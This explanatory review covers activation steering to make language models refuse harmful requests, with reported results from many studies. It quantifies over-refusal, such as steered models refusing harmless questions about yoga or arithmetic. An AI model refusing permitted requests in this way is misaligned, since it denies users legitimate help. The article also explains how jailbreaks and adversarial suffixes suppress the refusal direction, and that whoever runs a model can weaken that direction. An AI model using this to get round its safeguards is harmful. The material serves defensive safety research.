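# Activation Steering and Concept-Level Interventions for Strengthening Refusal in Language Models

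## How language models refuse requests, and what it means to change their activations

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Researchers have steered models towards a topic, a mood or more truthful answers. In safety work, they usually want a model to refuse hazardous requests more reliably while still answering ordinary ones.

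Most chat models already refuse many hazardous requests because their developers trained them to, but they do so inconsistently. A model may refuse a request that is worded plainly but answer the same request when it is worded unusually. Steering is one of several ways to reduce this inconsistency. It acts on the model's internal computation between the prompt and the first word of the answer.

### One request, from prompt to first word

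Suppose a user types "How do I get a stain out of wool?" Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also wraps the message in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The last few tokens of the prompt are therefore template markers.

The model, nearly always of the type called a transformer, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, uses 1,600 numbers per token; large models can use tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a part called the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that after L layers

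h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and a and m are what the attention and MLP parts of each layer contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation.

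After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the model starts its reply, that position is the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the activation there sets the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry". Over dozens of earlier layers, attention can carry information from the user's words to that position. In a worked example on Google's Gemma 2, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive across a stretch of harmful text but jumped when the researchers inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

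Once the model has produced a token, it appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

### Where refusals come from, and why they fail

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which gives it no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some fine-tuning methods train the model to imitate example answers. Others use preferences between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the model on pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely.

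This training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models token by token before and after safety training, and found that the two versions differed most in the first few tokens of the answer. Much of the training's effect is to make an opening such as "I cannot" more likely, and text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Making models without safety training begin with a refusal phrase closed much of the safety gap between them and the trained models. This shallowness does not seem inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and the 100th token of the answer.

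A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for being safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these causes succeeded on every prompt in a set of unsafe requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models.

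Those models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for the second cause. Wei and colleagues expected that larger models alone would not fix either problem. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Directions, and what it means to add one

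An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two activations is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to the directions of such arrows. If so, there is a direction for "this text is about weddings", and perhaps one for "this request is harmful". The further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly that concept is then present.

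The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis claims that every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction, while the weak version claims this only for some concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They found that a large share of these papers assumed the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear tools such as steering vectors. The hypothesis is most useful as a working assumption that concepts roughly correspond to directions, but even this is contested. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warns safety researchers against building on it.

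Two pieces of arithmetic carry most of the subject. The first is projection, which measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v. If v has length one, the projection is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The second is steering itself:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the steering strength α sets how much of it to add. In two dimensions, take an activation h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 moves the activation to (4.2, 2.6), which raises the projection by 2, to 4.6. The component perpendicular to v does not change. The later layers then process the altered vector as if the model had produced it.

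A common choice for v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. If the first set contains refused requests and the second contains answered ones, the result is a candidate refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, added a closely related vector in 13 open chat models and got refusals even to harmless requests. Adding such a vector can therefore strengthen refusal, but it is easy to add so much that the model also refuses requests it should answer.

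Steering by adding vectors took shape in 2023, after related work in the preceding years. In 2020 the Plug and Play Language Model used a separate classifier to nudge activations, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which was slow and had to be repeated for each new vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with activation addition, which runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other and adds the scaled difference during later runs. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it. Later in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering" for the wider programme of reading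 and editing a model's internal states. Contrastive activation addition, from Nina Rimsky and colleagues the same year, averages over many pairs of prompts instead of using one, which makes the vector depend less on the wording of any one prompt.

Steering changes a model's activations between layers as it runs, so only someone with access to those activations can do it. This includes a company serving its own model and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, but not an ordinary user of a commercial API, who can only send and receive text. An operator who can strengthen a refusal direction can also weaken it, so steering can defend against people who write prompts but not against whoever runs the model.

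### Four measures

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A model that declines 92 of 100 hazardous requests has a refusal rate of 92%. Many studies count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method is easy to run but crude, since it cannot show whether an answer is coherent or harmful. Arditi and colleagues therefore also used a separate classifier to judge each answer for safety.

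The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer or action. If 30 out of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. The attack success rate and the refusal rate can add up to less than 100%, because a model sometimes misinterprets the request or gives an off-topic answer.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" A model that refuses 20 out of 250 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 8%. Whatever the safeguard, this rate tends to rise as the attack success rate falls. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cyber-related coding tasks in 2026, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

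AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate harmful requests or answers from harmless ones. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 ranks about 98 in 100 such pairs correctly, while random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its operator sets the threshold too low.

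### Steering beside the other safeguards

An operator who wants more reliable refusals has at least four alternatives to activation steering. A safety prompt is an instruction placed in the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Input and output classifiers are separate filters that check the text going into and coming out of the model. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations without changing them.

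| Safeguard | What it needs | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | Control over the model's input | The input text | Almost nothing to set up; can lose force in long conversations |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, training data, computing power | The weights | A training run; later training can undo it |
| Input and output classifiers | A filter or second model around the first | What gets through, not the model | Extra computation and delay; some harmless uses blocked |
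| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | Nothing, until someone acts on the alarm | Very little computation; false alarms |
| Activation steering | Activations and, usually, contrasting examples | Activations during the run | Little computation; over-refusal and some lost ability |

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that prompting often does better than methods that intervene inside the model. They also find steering vectors brittle, because a vector computed from one set of examples often loses its effect on related tasks. They recommend steering as a complement to other methods and advise against using it as a safety tool on its own.

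*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) directly compares steering with fine-tuning. It applied DPO, a fine-tuning method, and three steering methods to three open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, using the same safety data. Under the more effective of two jailbreaks, the unprotected models complied with 41.1% of harmful requests on average. DPO cut that to 2.7%, contrastive activation addition to 40.7%, and the best steering method, a more elaborate one called flow-based steering, to 30.8%. Over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7% with DPO and to 28.1% with flow-based steering. Flow-based steering therefore increased over-refusal about as much as DPO but achieved only about a quarter of the reduction in harmful compliance.

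Two results soften this verdict. After the researchers fine-tuned the models further on harmless data, the attack success rate for DPO rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, though flow-based steering was still worse at 60.2%. Flow-based steering also sometimes matched or beat DPO with only a small set of carefully chosen examples. The quality of the examples mattered more to steering than their number, so vectors computed from better-suited data might do better than these did.

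Choosing between a classifier and a probe means trading accuracy against computation. Guan and colleagues tested both on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads the text, scored an AUROC of 0.996. A probe that averaged over a moving window of activations scored 0.971, but it needed only about 1/760,000 of Qwen3Guard's extra computation because it reused activations the model had already computed. With thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms, both caught about 96% of harmful answers, but the probe wrongly flagged 12.2% of the safe ones, more than twice Qwen3Guard's 5.6%. Deployed classifiers also raise false alarms. In September 2026, Anthropic said that the classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign uses because the model's growing ability in cybersecurity called for a wider safety margin.

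Operators can combine safeguards. In the same study, Guan and colleagues took the 14-billion-parameter DPO model whose protection had worn off and substituted a refusal for every answer the probe flagged. The average attack success rate fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. However, they had to replay the conversations through the larger model to get activations for the probe, which removed most of the efficiency advantage. None of their attackers adapted to the defence.

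## Computing a refusal direction and adding it

Computing a refusal direction as a difference in means takes a few hundred prompts and no training. Most later work follows the recipe of Arditi and colleagues, which has five steps:

1. Collect a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They kept a further 32 of each for step 4.
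2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the user's message.
3. For each layer and token, subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one: r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless. A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens yields 160 candidate vectors.
4. Test the candidates on the held-out prompts and keep one.
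5. While the model answers new requests, add the chosen vector to the activations at the layer it came from: h' = h + αr.

Subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels most of what the two sets share, such as the chat template, and leaves what separates them. The sets differ in harmfulness and also in refusal, because the models refuse nearly all of the plainly worded harmful prompts. Calling r a refusal direction is therefore an interpretation, since r may also reflect harmfulness.

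The length of r is the average gap between the two sets, whereas the vector in the earlier arithmetic example had length one. A strength of α = 1, which Arditi and colleagues used, therefore moves every activation by that full gap.

### A toy example

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless prompts average (1, 1), so

r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

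Only the first number separates the two sets, and the halfway point between them is 2. We assume the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.

If a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that its activation is (1.2, 2), on the harmless side, the model answers it. Steering with α = 1 moves the activation to (3.2, 2), on the harmful side, so the model refuses. But steering also moves a harmless request from (1, 2) to (3, 2), and the model refuses that too. Plain steering causes over-refusal because it adds the same vector, here (2, 0), to every activation.

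Lowering the steering strength α helps only a little. The model refuses the disguised request once α exceeds 0.4 and the harmless one once α exceeds 0.5, so any strength between the two would handle both correctly. This narrow range exists only because the disguised request still lay slightly further along r than the harmless one. If the jailbreak had moved the disguised request to 0.9 along r, any strength that made the model refuse it would also have made the model refuse the harmless one.

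### One direction in 13 models

Generating and judging full answers for every candidate vector would be slow. Arditi and colleagues instead looked at the probability that the model's first token would begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They expressed this as log-odds, which are zero when a refusal is exactly as likely as not. They then ranked the candidates by how strongly the model's refusals of harmful prompts depended on each direction, and discarded any candidate that failed one of three checks:

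- Adding the vector had to raise the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero.
- Taking the direction away could change the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts only slightly. The limit was a KL divergence of 0.1. (KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they match.)
- The vector had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the end of the model, a direction may simply correspond to a word like "I", and the researchers wanted something more general.

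The selection took about an hour for the largest models. The KL limit applies to removing the direction, not to adding it, so it protects a defender less than it seems to. Nothing in the procedure limits how much the added vector disturbs the model's behavior on harmless prompts, and the first check requires the vector to make the model refuse them.

The procedure found a usable direction in all 13 models, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding r at one layer while these models answered 100 new harmless instructions produced the refusals mentioned earlier. Without r, the models seldom refused these instructions. With r added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The strength of the effect varied considerably. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds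 of refusal reached 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which barely passed the first check. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also found that one dimension is enough to control the refusals that safety training produces, although several distinct directions work about equally well.

The direction works both ways, so the protection lasts only while the defender controls the running model.

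Making a model refuse yoga questions shows that the vector can cause refusal, but doesn't test it as a defence. Arditi and colleagues came closest to such a test when they studied how a jailbreak works inside Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal. The suffix reduced the last token's activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length did not. If jailbreaks work by shrinking this component, adding r should restore it. However, the researchers studied only one suffix on one small model, and they describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

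### Plain addition as a defence

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compare their more selective steering method with adding a plain refusal vector, using three open models. They disguised 100 harmful questions with seven kinds of jailbreak and had GPT-4o judge whether the model withstood each attempt. To check whether steering worsened responses to harmless requests, they used XSTest questions that sound alarming but are innocent, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

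| Model | Jailbreak attempts withstood | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 100% | 92.4% → 4% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% → 100% | 97.2% → 71.6% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% → 99.4% | 82% → 6% | 79% → 0% |

At full scale, as in the toy example, the vector stopped practically every jailbreak but left the models close to useless. The damage took different forms. Qwen still answered most of the XSTest questions but could no longer do arithmetic, so a defender who counted only refusals would have missed most of the harm. A weaker setting would presumably have reduced both the protection and the damage.

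A gentler version comes from Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, who call their method Refusal Activation Steering. They computed the means from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts, far more than the usual 128, and recorded activations at the first token of the assistant's turn. They added the vector at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and only while the model generated the first few tokens of its answer. This timing fits the earlier finding that safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. (Their printed formula subtracts the unsafe mean from the safe one, the reverse of the formula above, so producing refusals with it should take a negative strength.)

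They tested the method on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks. They compared it with a guard prompt, which reminds the model to act responsibly.

| | No defence | Guard prompt | Refusal Activation Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all prompts | 51.9% | 47.3% | 31.3% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 45.1% | 49.9% | 68.6% |
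| Refusals of harmless prompts | 5.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

The abstract reports a 52% improvement in refusals and a 40% reduction in attack success. These are relative changes, and each amounts to about 21 percentage points, which is still a much larger gain than the guard prompt achieved. Over-refusal rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.1%, but the size of this increase is uncertain because it comes to only four extra refusals on 210 harmless prompts. Borah and colleagues also had a language model rate the answers, and the average rating rose from 0.65 to 0.80. But that rating combines harmfulness, toxicity and coherence, so it could rise even if the text became less coherent. They did not test knowledge or mathematics, where Qwen did worse in the previous experiment.

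Steering worked well when the harmful intent was explicit, as in requests for defamatory fiction. It tended to fail on technical requests, such as those about chemical mixtures, where a benign framing makes a helpful answer look plausible. Borah and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction is poorly separated from factual knowledge in these cases, but they did not test this. If the pattern holds, plain steering is weakest on some of the requests that defenders most want refused.

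### Letting a small network set the strength

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, avoid choosing one layer and one strength by hand. In their method, Weighted Activation Steering, a small neural network called the controller reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt. It outputs an overall magnitude s and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each layer. The activation at layer l then becomes

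h'_l = h_l + α · s · w_l · d

where d is a refusal vector of length one and α is fixed at 2. The vector does not come from averages over prompts. It is the difference between the vectors that the model's output stage uses for typical refusal words and those it uses for typical answering words. Hegazy and colleagues trained the controller to output s = 1 for harmful prompts and s = 0 for harmless ones, which makes this partly a conditional method.

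Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 32% to 93% on ToxicChat, a test drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and from 12.2% to 78.9% on jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. On AdvBench, a set of undisguised harmful requests, it rose from 91.5% to 98.8%. Mistral 7B's rate on AdvBench rose from 10.2% to 98.2%.

The measured side effects were moderate. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, and Mistral's fell from 57.1% to 54.2%. Mistral also lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Each token took about 30% to 60% longer to generate, depending on the model. When a judge compared answers to ordinary requests, it preferred the steered and unsteered models about equally often. None of these tests consists of innocent requests that sound dangerous, which a controller is most likely to misjudge.

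It is also doubtful that the controller learned which layers matter, because its training objective scored only the value of s, not the layer weights. Hegazy and colleagues argue that useful weights emerged anyway, citing weight patterns that differ between kinds of harm. But the average weight was 0.509, close to the 0.5 an untrained output of this type would give. The gains may come more from spreading the vector over many layers and switching it off for harmless prompts than from finely adjusting the weight of each layer.

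### Which layer and which token

The best layer for steering is usually somewhere in the middle of the model. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, steered ten models and found that layers around the midpoint worked, while steering at a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense. But the layers that Arditi and colleagues selected ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

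Different selection methods lead to different layers. For closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models with 32 layers, Arditi and colleagues chose layer 12, Marshall and colleagues chose layer 15, and Borah and colleagues chose layer 20. The first two teams judged layers by how steering changed the model's output. Borah and colleagues took the layer where safe and unsafe prompts formed the most clearly separated clusters. This method is quicker, but adding a vector at a layer with good separation may not change the answer.

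Researchers must decide at which tokens to record activations and at which to add the vector. They nearly always record at the end of the prompt, because in ordinary language models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token in the middle of the request carries no information about how the request ends. The last token is the usual choice, and it worked best in nine of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied the same method to newer models and got the best vectors from the last token in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen3 8B.

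Masked diffusion language models fill in a masked answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction also controls refusal in three of these models. Because these models process the whole prompt at once, the direction can be computed even from tokens that come before the user's message. The experiments used the direction to weaken refusal and did not test it as a defence.

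Cheng and colleagues add the vector to every token of the prompt and the answer. Borah and colleagues add it only to the first tokens of the answer, which disturbs less of the text but gives no further push toward refusal if the model starts to comply later.

### How much to add

Values of α from different studies are not comparable, because the vectors have different lengths. The shape of the trade-off, however, is the same across studies. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived this shape mathematically for difference-in-means vectors in a simplified model and checked the predictions on eleven real models.

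As α grows, the probability of the target concept follows an S-curve: it rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Meanwhile the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The standard measure of this is cross-entropy, which is lower when predictions are better. For small α, it increases by approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

where V depends on how unevenly the vector raises and lowers the probabilities of different words. There is no term in α alone, and V is never negative. In this model, steering therefore always costs something, but a small amount of it costs very little, and halving the strength cuts the cost to a quarter. A useful setting lies where the S-curve has already risen and the cost is still low.

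Far beyond that point, the output stops depending on the prompt. Before a model converts its final activation into word probabilities, it rescales the activation to a standard size. In the toy example, α = 100 would move the disguised request to (201.2, 2) and the harmless one to (201, 2). Rescaling to length one turns both into roughly (1, 0.01), which removes nearly all the difference between them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw this in real models. With an extremely strong vector for joy, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of the preceding text. At some lower strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark and the output degenerated. Refusal was not among their twelve concepts, but the prompt's loss of influence at high strength follows from the rescaling step and should occur with any vector.

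Researchers find α by searching. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then looking below it for the value that best expresses the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes such a search for other traits. The search tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two candidate layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best one, and keeps only settings with an average coherence score of at least 75. For refusal, the search also has to cap the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a needless refusal is coherent text and would pass a coherence limit.

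Even a well-chosen α acts unevenly, because addition ignores how far an activation already extends along r. In the toy example, a plainly worded harmful request at (3, 1) would move to (5, 1), even though the model would already refuse it. Marshall and colleagues correct this by setting the component along r to a fixed value instead of adding to it. With the value set to the harmful average, the plainly worded request stays at (3, 1), while the disguised request and the harmless one both move to (3, 2). This makes the effect of α more predictable, but it does not reliably spare harmless requests. At a strength of 1.5, Llama 3 8B refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. Sparing harmless requests reliably requires a strength that depends on the request, which is the idea behind conditional steering.

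## What the refusal direction represents and how steering acts inside the model

The vector r may represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two, and defenders have a practical reason to find out which. A vector that represents refusal should make the model more likely to refuse any request, whereas with one that makes a request register as more harmful, whether the model refuses still depends on its existing refusal training.

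### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's message and the last token of the template that follows it. They had noticed that refusals depend heavily on the template tokens, even though the model has already processed the whole request by the end of the message. They wanted to know what changes between the two positions.

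Ordinary prompts cannot show this, because models refuse nearly all the plainly harmful ones and answer nearly all the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful prompts that models answered and harmless prompts that models refused, then checked whether the activations for each group were more like those for refused harmful prompts or answered harmless prompts.

| Where they recorded the activation | Harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
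|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | Close to other harmful requests | Close to other harmless requests |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Close to other answered requests | Close to other refused requests |

Activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the user's message, but by whether the model is about to refuse or comply at the end of the chat template that follows.

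Each place yields its own vector. The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the message is a harm direction, while the refusal direction comes from the end of the template. The two have little in common. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

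Adding either vector makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues told the model what a user wanted to do, such as make a cake, and asked whether this could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. It therefore had to use a word of agreement to call a request harmful and a word of refusal to call it harmless.

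Without steering, the model answered "No" about the cake. Adding the harm direction generally changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that, of the two, only the harm direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. The harm direction produced the word "Certainly", which a push towards refusing would be unlikely to do, so it must be doing something else. But in the researchers' example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction apparently favours "No" whether or not that is the right answer. If so, the unchanged answer about the cake is weak evidence about the model's judgement. A reader of their LessWrong post of the same title also objected that answering "No"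 to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work fairly shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. They expected mixed results if the model could answer in its own words.

The separation between the harm and refusal signals helps explain some failures of refusal. With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal falls while the harm signal stays high, so the model answers a request that it still represents as harmful. In over-refusal, the model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harm signal also stayed largely unchanged after they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

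Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a harm vector computed from one category may miss others. The separation between harm and refusal directions also prompted *HARC* (2026), which fine-tunes models to couple the two.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues described their single direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later work has tested whether that direction is the only one and whether it covers every kind of refusal.

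Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals on safety grounds, such as hate speech and help with crime, as well as refusals of questions that were too incomplete to answer or that treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

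Joad and colleagues treat this as evidence of distinct directions. The 11 vectors do differ, but they overlap much more than random directions would. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. If each vector were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another, every pair would have a cosine of 0.5. Adding any of the vectors would then shift the activation by the same amount along the shared part.

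The steering results are consistent with this. Joad and colleagues tested each vector on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts, depending on the vector, and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The share of prompts it handled correctly stayed at about 50%, so steering made it refuse more often without making it better at choosing what to refuse. Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model behaved much the same with most of the vectors. Refusal and over-refusal also rose together at weaker settings.

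The choice of vector did change the wording. The vector from questions that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it was not human, while the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a small core of features that all 11 kinds of refusal shared and a long tail tied to particular styles or topics.

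Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect on wording in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model questions about its own instructions, which it already declined to answer, and steered it by adding a vector computed from harmful requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals now mentioned danger and illegality. Such words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave a rate of about 2 or lower. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. Both experiments used only ten test prompts, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the change.

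Taking a difference in means is only one way to find a refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent, adjusting a random vector until it could both induce and suppress refusal, with a penalty for side effects on harmless prompts. On XSTest, models refused more of the harmful requests at any given level of over-refusal with these vectors than with the difference in means.

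The same kind of search turned up whole regions of directions that work. Wollschläger and colleagues describe them as cones. A cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are N directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions it is the wedge between b₁ and b₂. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in smaller models.

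Directions at right angles are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Changing an activation along one leaves its projection onto the other unchanged only at that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one such direction also weakened the other in later layers, because those layers mix the two. They then searched for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. They optimised every direction towards the same target answers, so there may be others that this search could not find.

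These cones are compatible with the finding in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one dimension is enough. That study measured the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control, whereas the size of a cone reflects how many alternative directions are available.

The study built sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of examples, using three standard techniques. A steered answer counted as a success only if it was coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, adding a single direction induced refusal and removing it suppressed refusal. Using more directions improved neither effect by much. This held in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, although one of the three techniques did not give effective control in Llama.

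The researchers also tested refusals unrelated to safety by giving the model harmless questions and instructing it to decline everything. Even five directions, computed from pairs of refusing and helpful answers, could not reliably control these refusals. Removing these directions had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Removing the safety directions also had little effect on the instructed refusals. The single-direction account therefore holds up as a claim about what is enough to control safety refusals, but it does not describe everything a model does when it declines a request.

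### Which parts of the model carry the effect

Steering produces most of its effect through a small part of the computation after the steered layer. Cheng and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection within the model contributed to the change in the next token. They then let steering affect only the most important connections and held the others at their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections alone recovered almost none of it.

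Refusal vectors trained by gradient descent in Gemma and Llama had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the difference-in-means vector, yet the connections they acted through overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Connections identified with one vector also worked for the others. This may be why such different vectors control refusal about equally well.

Attention scores determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and attention values are the information it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues used a vector to steer models towards refusing 100 harmless requests, blocked its effect on one component at a time, and counted how many requests the models answered. A low count means that steering still worked despite the block.

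| What the researchers shielded from steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention scores | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Attention values | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Steering therefore acts mainly through the MLPs and the values that attention copies, and hardly at all by changing where the model attends. On average across this test and one on harmful requests, shielding the attention scores from steering reduced its effect by 8.83%, while shielding the values reduced it by 64%.

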